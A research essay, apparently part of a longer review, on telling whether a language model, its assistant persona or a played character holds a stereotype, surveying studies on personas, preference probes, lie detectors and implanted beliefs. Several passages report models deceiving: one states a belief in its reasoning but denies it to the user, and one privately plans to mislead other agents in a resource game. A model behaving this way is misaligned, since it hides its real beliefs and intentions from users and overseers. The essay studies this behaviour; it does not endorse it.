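The researcher can also test the intervention on the stories with ordinary first names. These require the same reading but don't involve age, so the intervention should not change the answers. If it changes them as much as the answers about the grandfather, the direction carries something that the model needs to understand the story.

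## Whose attitude would it be: the model's, the assistant's or a character's?

An intervention may show that a stereotype affects a model's answer without showing whose answer it was. Endorsement requires an effect on the model's own judgments, but a language model can answer in almost any voice, and a stereotype may influence its answers in only some of them.

### A mixture of authors

A base model, which is a language model that developers have not yet turned into a chat assistant, has learned only to continue text. If the cab story appears in a comedian's routine, the model will probably name the grandfather, but if it appears in a reading test, the model may answer that there isn't enough information to tell. Neither answer reflects the model's own attitude more than the other.

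Often the text doesn't make clear who is writing. A good predictor then has to average over the authors who might have written it:

P(answer | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(answer | author, text)

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the author is prejudiced and would name the grandfather 90 per cent of the time, and a 70 per cent chance that the author is careful and would name him 10 per cent of the time. The model should give "the grandfather" a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Neither author has the mild prejudice that this figure seems to show. If the text also contains a sentence that a careful author is nine times as likely to write as a prejudiced one, the probability falls to about 0.14, although the model has received no new information about old people.

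Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model as a simulator and the characters it can produce as simulacra. They illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind throughout the game, whereas a chatbot built on a language model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start. If the player gives up and has the chatbot generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with the game so far.

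In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or preferences of its own, and "there is no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". A user who gets a base model to abuse old people has shown that the model can produce an abusive character, but hasn't uncovered a dislike of old people in the model itself. If this is right, only a character can endorse a stereotype.

A character can still be wrong through an honest mistake or by making things up. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Playing an honest assistant, it names France as the champions. They compare this to a person's honest mistake and expect the same answer each time the program runs, whereas the answers should vary when a model is making things up. Similarly, a model that has learned an exaggerated figure for older people's trouble with phones could repeat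 it every time while playing an honest assistant.

Their argument concerns base models. They say it is unclear how far the argument applies after further training, and that the distinction between simulator and character may then start to break down. This matters because most people use chat models, which have had such training.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, extend the idea to chat models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. They compare the underlying model to an author. It makes sense to discuss what a character in a novel believes, but the novelist need not share those beliefs.

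On this account, an attitude towards old people could belong to the Assistant in a fairly ordinary sense, as one of the traits that explain its behaviour. The role-play view also allows characters to have apparent attitudes. The persona selection model adds a reason to expect that one character's attitudes will be stable enough to study.

Marks and colleagues predict that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. They explain emergent misalignment this way. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. The effect disappears if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it then no longer suggests malice.

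A researcher could test the persona selection model on stereotypes by training a language model on support conversations in which seventy-year-olds get the beginner's instructions regardless of what they ask. The persona selection model predicts that the Assistant will become more like someone who underestimates older people, and will name the grandfather more often in stories that were not in the training data. The effect should be weaker if each training conversation explains that the customer had asked for the beginner's version.

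Some of the evidence comes from activations. Features found in a base model usually work in its chat version too. A direction that separates the Assistant from other characters also already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be lopsided, because representations that a model first learns in later training could be harder to interpret.

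A mistake in a novel can be the author's rather than the character's. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have meant the character to be wrong or may not have known better. Similarly, a model might name the grandfather because it represents the Assistant as someone who assumes old people can't use phones, or because it misreads stories about old people whichever character it is playing.

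Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, an alien agent plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In that case, an attitude could belong to neither the Assistant nor any other character. One way to look for such an attitude is to check whether any preference stays the same when the persona changes.

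### From choices to a preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a preference in two chat models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed a model two tasks at a time, in random order, and had it choose one to complete.

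From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers it. They used a Thurstonian model, in which the probability of choosing task A over task B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is a task's average utility, σ² is the variance in its utility from one choice to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1 higher than B's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time. Fitting finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable.

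Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the activations at the end of the user's message. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

They wanted to know whether this vector was evaluative or descriptive. An evaluative representation marks how favourable something is to the model in its current context, while a descriptive one marks some other property. In their example, ice cream can be good, which is evaluative, or cold, which is descriptive. A probe might predict that a model prefers algebra to fraud by detecting algebra, without detecting how the model evaluates it. They therefore set three tests.

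An evaluative representation should predict preferences for new tasks. On topics the probe had not trained on, its predictions correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.834 and with Qwen's at 0.872. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text. These vectors contain a task's topic and wording but not how Gemma or Qwen responds to it. The encoder probe predicted utilities less well, especially on new topics.

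The representation should also change when the preference changes. When a prompt told a model that it adored or hated something, such as cheese, the change in the probe's scores for tasks on that subject correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. A subtler version changed only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, to give the character a like or dislike. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched that sentence had the largest change in score among 50 tasks.

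Finally, changing the representation should change the choice. The researchers added the preference vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. As they varied the strength and sign of this change, Gemma's probability of choosing a given task ranged from about 1 to 99 per cent. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

The last test failed on Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's, but pushing along its direction had only about a fifteenth of the effect it had on Gemma. Even on Gemma, removing the direction left 98 to 99 per cent of choices unchanged. So the preference vector can control Gemma's choices but isn't necessary for them. If it encoded a stereotype, removing it would do little to make the model fairer.

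### The evil persona

Gilg and colleagues used a prompt that describes Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, and added a reply that did what each request asked. They then took the probe's score at the end of each reply and subtracted the harmless version's score from the harmful version's.

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
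|---|---|---|
| Trained on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Trained on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The harmless version scored higher on the probe with no persona, but the order reversed with the evil persona. The probe was trained only on the default assistant's choices, so Gemma seems to represent what the evil persona likes along the same direction as what the assistant likes. A prompt for Aura, a persona who claims to have feelings, reduced the difference without reversing it, so adding a persona isn't enough to reverse the order.

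The text encoder's score did not reverse, which suggests that the content of the conversation can't fully explain the result. The comparison is imperfect because the encoder's probe also learned from preferences and may have picked up some evaluative information. A clear reversal for harm appeared only on Gemma, at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and on Qwen in both positions, the difference shrank towards zero but didn't change sign.

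The probe might instead have detected whether a text complies with the persona's instructions. Gilg and colleagues argue against this with their interventions. When they added the vector to a harmless task, the evil persona chose that task over a harmful one, contrary to its instructions.

### What the personas share

The study then compared seven personas: the default assistant, the evil persona, Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. The assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the evil persona's. This was the baseline, because a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have predicted the evil persona's choices about that badly. The assistant's probe did better, with a correlation of +0.243 between its predictions and those choices. Every probe trained on one persona beat the corresponding baseline on each of the other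 six.

A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, so the personas share some, but far from all, of the mechanisms behind their preferences. The interventions had a larger effect. The assistant's vector controlled choices under all six other personas, moving the probability from about 5 to 95 per cent on average.

When the researchers pushed the model's activations along this direction during open-ended conversation, the evil persona became more evil. The same push changed what the default assistant wrote but did not make it noticeably evil. The direction therefore seems to mark what the current persona favours, rather than a fixed set of things the model likes.

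Gilg and colleagues also looked for one persona whose preferences were behind all the others. When they used a probe trained on one persona to predict another's choices, its predictions resembled the first persona's preferences (an average correlation of 0.674) more than the assistant's (0.375). If the assistant's preferences were behind every persona's, the probe's errors might have leaned towards the assistant. After accounting for the two personas involved, they found that what remained of the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences most, with the assistant's second and two others close behind.

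This is evidence against Gemma having the same set of task preferences in every role, though it could still have a set that these choices don't reveal. The six personas other than the default assistant also all came from prompts. When further training gave Qwen a sadistic persona, probes hardly transferred between that persona and the default assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. On a small version of Llama, probes did transfer to characters that other researchers had created by training. How much personas share may depend on the model and on how the persona was made.

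### The same tests for a social group

Gilg and colleagues studied preferences among tasks, not attitudes to groups. To adapt their method, a researcher could give a model two support requests that differ only in the customer's age, mentioned in passing, and have it choose which to answer. Swapping the ages between the requests would distinguish a preference for one request from a preference for a customer.

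| Test | Tasks | Social groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The probe predicts choices on new topics | The probe predicts which customer the model chooses when the requests are new |
| Change | Scores change when a persona likes different tasks | Scores for older customers rise when a persona likes older people |
| Control | Pushing the activations for a task makes the model choose it | Pushing the activations for a customer's age makes the model choose that customer |

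The probe might still detect how popular a group is rather than how the persona feels about it. To test this, one prompt could describe a phone-shop worker who loves serving older customers although his colleagues avoid them, and another could describe a worker who avoids older customers although his colleagues love serving them. A probe that measures the persona's attitude should score older customers higher for the first worker, while one that measures popularity should score them higher for the second.

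Even a probe that passed would measure liking for older people, and the phone-shop worker who loves older customers might still assume that none of them can use an app. To measure endorsement of the stereotype, the researcher would have to replace the choice of customer with a judgment about who struggled. The test of change would then use two personas who reject the stereotype, one who likes old people and one who dislikes them.

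### Default belief

Another option is to treat the default assistant's view as the model's and check whether it can be recovered while the model plays someone else. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a default belief as a stance that the helpful assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They check consistency by generating five answers to each question. With so few answers, an assistant that gave a particular answer only 80 per cent of the time would still give it all five times in about a third of cases.

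Von Klinski and colleagues gave three models fifteen personas who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The dataset contains 8,916 answers, half from the personas and half from the default assistant. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, even if the persona would believe it, because the user gets the same misinformation either way.

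In the simpler test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by detecting the persona's prompt. In the harder test, the true and false answers both follow the persona's prompt. The table gives AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that scores below 0.5 tends to rank the false answers as more truthful.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
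|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, some with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column comes from a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, the prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the test would compare "(13)" with "[11]". The earlier probes in the table mostly favoured the wrong answer, so they seem to have learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions as well as whether it is true.

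The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They trained it partly on prompts that ordered the model to answer falsely, so that obedient answers were not always true. It did well in both persona tests on all three models, which is good evidence that information about the assistant's default belief remains in the activations during role-play. But on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed every test for a known confusion almost perfectly and still scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt, so some sources of confusion evidently remain unidentified.

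This method would need changes before it could be used for stereotypes. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions on which the default assistant disagreed with the facts, which would have excluded any false stereotype the assistant accepted. Most people also share the default assistant's remaining beliefs, such as that the Earth is round, so the results don't separate what the assistant accepts from what the public believes.

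It is also hard to guarantee that the assistant has no incentive to lie. An assistant that has learned to deny sweeping claims about groups might reject "old people are bad with phones" in all five answers and still name the grandfather in most stories. For stereotypes, the default view should therefore include what the assistant does in stories and advice as well as what it says when asked directly.

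### Answering as an insider or an outsider

A study of dialect shows how much the answer can depend on the persona. Straattaal, or "street language", is a variety of urban Dutch with many words from the languages of migrant communities, such as *doekoe* for money. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate Straattaal and Standard Dutch on scales from 0 to 100. Some prompts told the model to answer as someone who uses Straattaal, some as someone who doesn't, and some gave no such instruction.

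The models rated Straattaal less favourably than Standard Dutch when told to answer as an outsider, and more favourably when told to answer as a speaker. The difference between the two varieties changed by 68.1 points. With no such instruction, the difference was 11.8 points from the outsider's and 56.3 from the speaker's, so the default was much closer to the outsider's than to a neutral midpoint.

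The instruction had less effect on the association with migrants, which differed by only 13.2 points between the two perspectives. This would make sense if both personas drew on the same knowledge of who speaks Straattaal and evaluated it differently. But the pattern wasn't consistent, since the association with the Randstad, the urban west of the Netherlands, changed by 40.8 points.

Oldenhof and colleagues also surveyed people, and the 20 who consistently described themselves as speakers gave evaluations about 21 points more favourable than the 42 who consistently said they weren't. The instruction produced a difference more than three times as large, though the human samples were small. A model told to answer as a speaker has to predict what a speaker would say, so its rating is partly evidence of what it has learned about speakers' attitudes. It may have exaggerated those attitudes, much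 as people exaggerate the traits of a group.

### Three possible bearers

A stereotyped judgment could belong to the default assistant, to whichever persona is answering, or to something in the model that stays the same across personas. In the invented example below, three models are given many ambiguous stories like the one about the cab. The figures show how often each model names the older character.

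| Persona | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Campaigner against ageism | 4% | 8% | 57% |
| Man who despises old people | 90% | 92% | 93% |

All three models can play the man who despises old people, which requires them to know the stereotype. Model X's assistant doesn't rely on it. Model Y relies on the stereotype when it responds as the assistant, but not when it plays the campaigner. In model Z, the stereotype affects even a character who would reject it.

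For most practical purposes, the default assistant seems the best choice. It is the persona that most users meet, and it answers when nobody has asked for another view, as the definition of endorsement requires. It is also definite enough to test, since researchers can repeat the stories without a persona and intervene on the activations. Gilg and colleagues found that adding "You are a helpful assistant" hardly changed Gemma's preferences, with a correlation of 0.975. But a phone company that deploys the same model as a brash young technology expert should test that persona to learn how it will treat customers.

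Attributing attitudes to each persona helps reveal such differences. A researcher can change the persona, keep the story fixed, and see whether the judgment changes. The result means little if the prompt supplied the attitude, as it does for the man who despises old people. A prompt for a 1950s office manager that never mentions age would be more informative. If he gives a seventy-year-old network engineer the beginner's instructions, the model supplied the attitude. It may have done so because it represents a stereotype of 1950s managers.

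Whatever stays constant across personas comes closest to what people usually mean by the model's own attitude. A constant representation of the stereotype isn't enough, because the campaigner and the man who despises old people both need to know the stereotype. Its effect on judgments has to stay constant, including on the judgments of characters who reject the stereotype, and this happens only in model Z.

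Even model Z may just be bad at writing unprejudiced characters, like a novelist who gives everyone the same mistaken ideas. A researcher could investigate this by intervening on the phone stereotype separately under each persona. If removing it stopped both the assistant and the campaigner from naming the grandfather, but the model could still report what most people think, the stereotype would be shaping judgments in both roles. Whether the attitude belonged to the characters or to their author would then matter less to older users, because changing the persona would not protect them from it.

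## How can the tests be checked on models whose attitudes are known?

If a truth probe and an intervention give conflicting results about whether an ordinary model endorses a stereotype, researchers can't tell which test is wrong, because nobody knows the model's attitude. They could instead give a model an attitude on purpose and see which tests detect it. Psychologists did something similar when they created associations in the laboratory by telling people that an unfamiliar object was good or bad.

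### Training does not guarantee belief

Giving a model an attitude is harder than it sounds. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) discuss a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model might have come to believe this, it might still represent the sky as blue, or it might have learned the reply as a reflex, with no view about the sky's colour. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs their makers attributed to them.

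*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares how strongly models represent the true and false versions of a claim after being trained to assert the false one. The models sometimes still represented the true version more strongly, and the wider that gap was, the more the model misbehaved on other subjects.

Checking what a trained model believes is also circular, because showing that it holds a belief it denies requires a way to detect beliefs, which the new test was meant to provide. Cooney and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of them had learned to treat every user as female. When asked to translate a user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was a woman and chose the feminine forms. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that they were female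 but answered that it had no information.

Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities on thirteen such models. On ordinary models prompted to lie, these methods had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. On the trained models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Another language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues point out that they had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning. That selection favours a test that reads the reasoning, and any other method of confirming a belief would likewise favour tests that resemble it.

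### How deeply a false fact takes hold

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including reasons and consequences. A language model turned this description into news articles, papers, textbook chapters and other documents, then criticized and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages kept Llama from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. For comparison, the researchers tried persuasive prompts and a technique that edits the model's weights directly.

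They used three ways to judge the depth of a belief, such as the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. The researchers asked for the code for a smart oven, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness** is whether the belief survives pressure. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
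- **Internal representation** is whether a truth probe trained on general knowledge now scores the false version as true and the true version as false.

Weight editing worked poorly. Prompting and document training both led models to use the false facts in other tasks. Under pressure, the prompted models often gave up those facts, while the document-trained models mostly defended them. Longer reasoning made little difference.

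The ordinary truth probe missed much of this contrast. After either method, it scored most of the false facts as true, except those that contradicted basic science. A high score therefore can't show whether the model has come to accept a claim or the claim is only stated in its prompt.

The researchers then tried a stricter probe. They put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model, added 20 subjects they had not altered, and looked for any direction that separated true from false. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The table shows the results for document training.

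| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe still tell it was false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | For two of five |
| Technical detail | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
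| Basic science | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Models were also most likely to abandon implanted facts that contradicted basic science when challenged. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Even if a probe can pick out an implanted fact, the model may still believe it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been detecting a trace of that wording.

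Slocum and colleagues found that plausible claims were the easiest to implant, and most stereotypes would probably count as plausible. But they tested isolated facts, and say their results may not extend to connected systems of belief or to normative beliefs.

A model can also repeat a false fact almost every time it is asked, while its decisions change much less. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In a card game that depended on knowing the capitals, they made choices that fitted the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. The variety of the documents may matter, since Slocum and colleagues found that it was a main reason the facts they taught their models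 carried over to other tasks. In any case, a model that repeats a stereotype after training hasn't necessarily learned to judge people by it.

### A trained belief about a group of people

*Social Priors*, an October 2026 study by Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, comes closer to implanting a stereotype. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 documents describing the people who use AI assistants. The sets matched in scenarios, professions and formats, but differed in users' motives. Most users wanted to help other people in one set and to exploit them in another. In the third, users mainly pursued legitimate goals of their own, and in the fourth, they mainly just wanted to finish a task.

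The researchers fitted a truth probe to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, along with their negations. They then tested it in fifteen models on 200 held-out statements, and its AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00. This shows that the probe still worked after the training, but the held-out statements covered the same subjects as the ones used to fit it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a stricter check, training a probe on three subjects and testing it on a fourth, and reports AUCs of 0.947 and 0.966 on two models.

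The probe tracked the trained beliefs. Using each model's activations, it scored that model's own account of users as truer than the other three accounts, including on nine separate claims for each account. When the researchers negated the claims, the scores for a model's own account fell relative to the others in all twelve cases. A probe that responded only to familiar words would not have shown this pattern, but one that responded to how likely a sentence was might have.

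The training also changed how the models treated people. In a trust game, a model received $10 and decided how much to send to another player. The amount sent tripled, and the other player could return some of it. When given no information about that player's past behaviour, models trained on helpful users expected more back and sent more to people than models trained on exploitative users did.

The most relevant comparison for stereotypes used players with identical records of fair dealing. The models trained on exploitative users sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to someone described as a regular user of AI assistants, so belonging to that group counted against a player despite an equally good record. The models trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 to each. But both kinds of model predicted nearly the same return from the AI user ($14.90 and $15.20), so an expectation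 of being cheated doesn't fully explain why they sent that user different amounts.

General stinginess can't explain it either. When the record showed exploitation, the suspicious models sent 8 cents to a person and $7.19 to a random device that had produced the same returns. They also saw bad intentions in 78 per cent of harmless requests, while no other model did so in more than 2 per cent. Kumar and colleagues add that these models hardly changed their view of ambiguous requests after seeing a user's earlier, exploitative ones. But the models already saw bad intentions in 99 per cent of ambiguous requests, so there was almost no room for an increase.

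Cooperation also suffered in a simulation where five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. Whatever they left each month doubled, up to that limit. Five copies of the original model kept the stock going for all twelve months. When one suspicious model replaced one of them, the fish ran out early in all fifteen groups, after 3.7 months on average. When the replacement was a model trained on helpful users, the fish lasted all twelve months in fourteen of fifteen groups.

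In every run, the suspicious model privately planned to mislead the others. It also scored higher on tests of manipulative traits and helped with malicious requests more often, so it had learned more than a belief about users. A test that separated these models might be detecting a change in the model's own character. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training on liberal or conservative conversations also had wide effects. The models' opinions shifted less on questions further from the training topics, but the training still affected other tasks, including one on gender bias.

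Each of the four sets of documents that Kumar and colleagues used presented its account of users as true. The study therefore shows that a truth probe can track a belief instilled by training, but not that the probe would give a claim a lower score if the model had learned only that other people believe it.

### Documents that say a claim is false

Training a model on documents that call a stereotype false may not produce a model that knows the stereotype without accepting it. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on invented stories, including one in which the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Penman put strongly worded notes before and after each document stating that everything in it was imaginary.

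Penman then asked the model questions about the stories and counted how often it identified the claims as fictional. For the Sheeran story, it did so 22 per cent of the time, whether it had been trained with or without the notes. Across four sets of documents, the average with notes was about 9 per cent. In one set the notes seemed to lower the rate from 30 per cent to zero, although the 30 per cent figure was very uncertain. The notes clearly did little to help the model identify the claims as fictional, but the measure doesn't show that it asserted the story in all its other answers.

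A model can follow such a note when both the note and the story are in its prompt. Penman suggests that the note may have little effect in training because it is short compared with the document. Nearly all the tokens the model learns to predict belong to the story, and a model that treats the story as true can predict them about as well as one that treats it as fiction.

Knowing a stereotype could turn into endorsing it in the same way. An article against ageism might repeat in every paragraph that old people can't use phones and reject the idea only at the end. But the comparison is loose, because real articles usually argue against a stereotype in the same sentences that describe it, and they appear among many other texts on the subject. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes protecting models from misinformation by training them on false claims with explicit labels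 and corrections. Penman's results suggest that most of the protection would have to come from the corrections.

Other kinds of training taught the model the story along with its disclaimer. One trained the model to imitate the answers of a copy that had the disclaimer in its prompt, and the model then identified the claims as fictional at least 95 per cent of the time. Penman's method, which adjusts the changes that each document makes to the model's weights, reached about 91 per cent. A second version, which taught the model to attribute the stories to a safety evaluation by a named research group, did even better. These results suggest that a model can learn a claim together with its source.

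Studies of claims attributed to other people are harder to find. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) is the closest. It replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The model was given definitions matching strings to names, each labeled with one of two other random strings that served as its source. In the first stage of training, the questions and answers always agreed with the definitions from one source and never with those from the other. In the second stage, both sources were attached to definitions for new names, with no answers to check them against.

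The model relied more on what the reliable source said, even though nothing in the second stage showed which source was right. The difference was small, and in the first stage the model had also absorbed some of the unreliable source's claims. The effect was stronger in larger models. This suggests that a model can learn to discount a source that is usually wrong. The phrase "most people think" may not work like such a source, because most of what people think about everyday matters is true. A model that learned to trust the phrase would usually be right, but that trust might also lead it to accept a popular stereotype.

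### An experiment with an invented group

A direct test would need models that learned the same stereotype, some from texts that present it as true and others from texts that present it as false. An invented group makes this possible because it can't have appeared in the models' earlier training data. Suppose the Veskans are the people of a fictional island and the stereotype is that they are bad with phones.

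1. **Write matching documents.** Every document has three versions with the same format, length and events. The asserting version says that outsiders think Veskans are bad with phones, and that they are right. The reporting version says that outsiders think so, and that they are wrong. The neutral version mentions Veskans and phones equally often but says nothing about their ability. The asserting version has to mention the outsiders too, or the first two models would differ in what they know about public opinion as well as in what they accept.
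2. **Train several copies on each version.** The researcher mixes in ordinary web pages and uses ten copies per version, each with the documents in a different order. A second invented group with the opposite trait would show whether the results depend on the name "Veskan".
3. **Check what the copies learned.** All the copies in the first two groups should be able to report the outsiders' view. The researcher then gives them tasks that never mention the stereotype, such as planning how many staff a Veskan phone shop needs to teach beginners. If the reporting copies plan for customers who can't use phones, they have accepted the stereotype despite the denials. The researcher would have to retrain them, perhaps on answers from a copy that has the denial in its prompt.
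4. **Run every candidate test on all three groups.** These tests should differ from the tasks in the previous step, so that a test doesn't succeed merely by repeating the check.

The candidate tests might include an ordinary probe and a truth probe. The researcher trains the ordinary probe on sentences about people who struggle or cope with phones, then applies it to "The Veskan took out a phone." The truth probe scores the sentence "Veskans are bad with phones" from 0 for false to 1 for true. All the numbers below are invented.

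| Measure | Asserting | Reporting | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that outsiders would expect the Veskan to struggle | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Ordinary probe: probability of trouble with the phone | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Truth probe: score for the stereotype | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The first row confirms that the reporting copies learned the stereotype. The ordinary probe easily separates both trained groups from the neutral one, so it would seem to work in a study without the reporting copies. But it can't tell the asserting copies from the reporting ones. If its scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across copies, the standard error of the difference between the group means is 0.05 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.022, so the gap of 0.02 is less than one standard error. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the truth probe's gap of 0.56 is more than eight standard errors.

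The experiment would also supply the error rates needed for Bayes' rule. Suppose that the truth probe scores above 0.5 for nine of the ten asserting copies and one of the ten reporting copies. For a researcher who starts from a 30 per cent chance of endorsement, a positive result would raise it to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

if the same rates held for ordinary models. A fourth group, trained on tables showing how many Veskans have trouble with phones, could show whether a test also confuses endorsement with base-rate knowledge.

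### From Veskans to grandfathers

Those rates might not hold for stereotypes that a model picked up in pretraining, the original training on ordinary text, because a test that works on an implanted stereotype could fail on these. Cooney and colleagues' probes similarly worked when a prompt made a model lie but mostly failed when training did.

The Veskan copies learn about one group from thousands of documents that all agree. Models learn about old people from millions of texts that contradict one another, and much of what those texts convey isn't stated as a claim. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) indicates that a model can absorb a belief from the way people react, without reading it stated. From a story in which a son sighs when his father asks about the phone, a model might therefore learn something that it would not learn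 from the Veskan documents. In the same study, ten models chose among beliefs about oneself, such as being capable or worthless, before any further training. In six of them, the most common choice changed with the setting. If attitudes to real groups are equally unsettled, a test calibrated on ten copies with firm views may give unclear results.

The order of training also matters. A chat model learns about old people before it learns to reject sweeping claims about groups, whereas the Veskan copies learn the stereotype last, so no later training has taught them to hide it. A researcher could approximate the usual order by mixing the Veskan documents into the pretraining text of a small model and then training it as an assistant that denies all stereotypes. If the truth probe still separated the asserting copies from the reporting ones when every copy denied the claim, we would have much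 better reason to trust it in the grandfather case.
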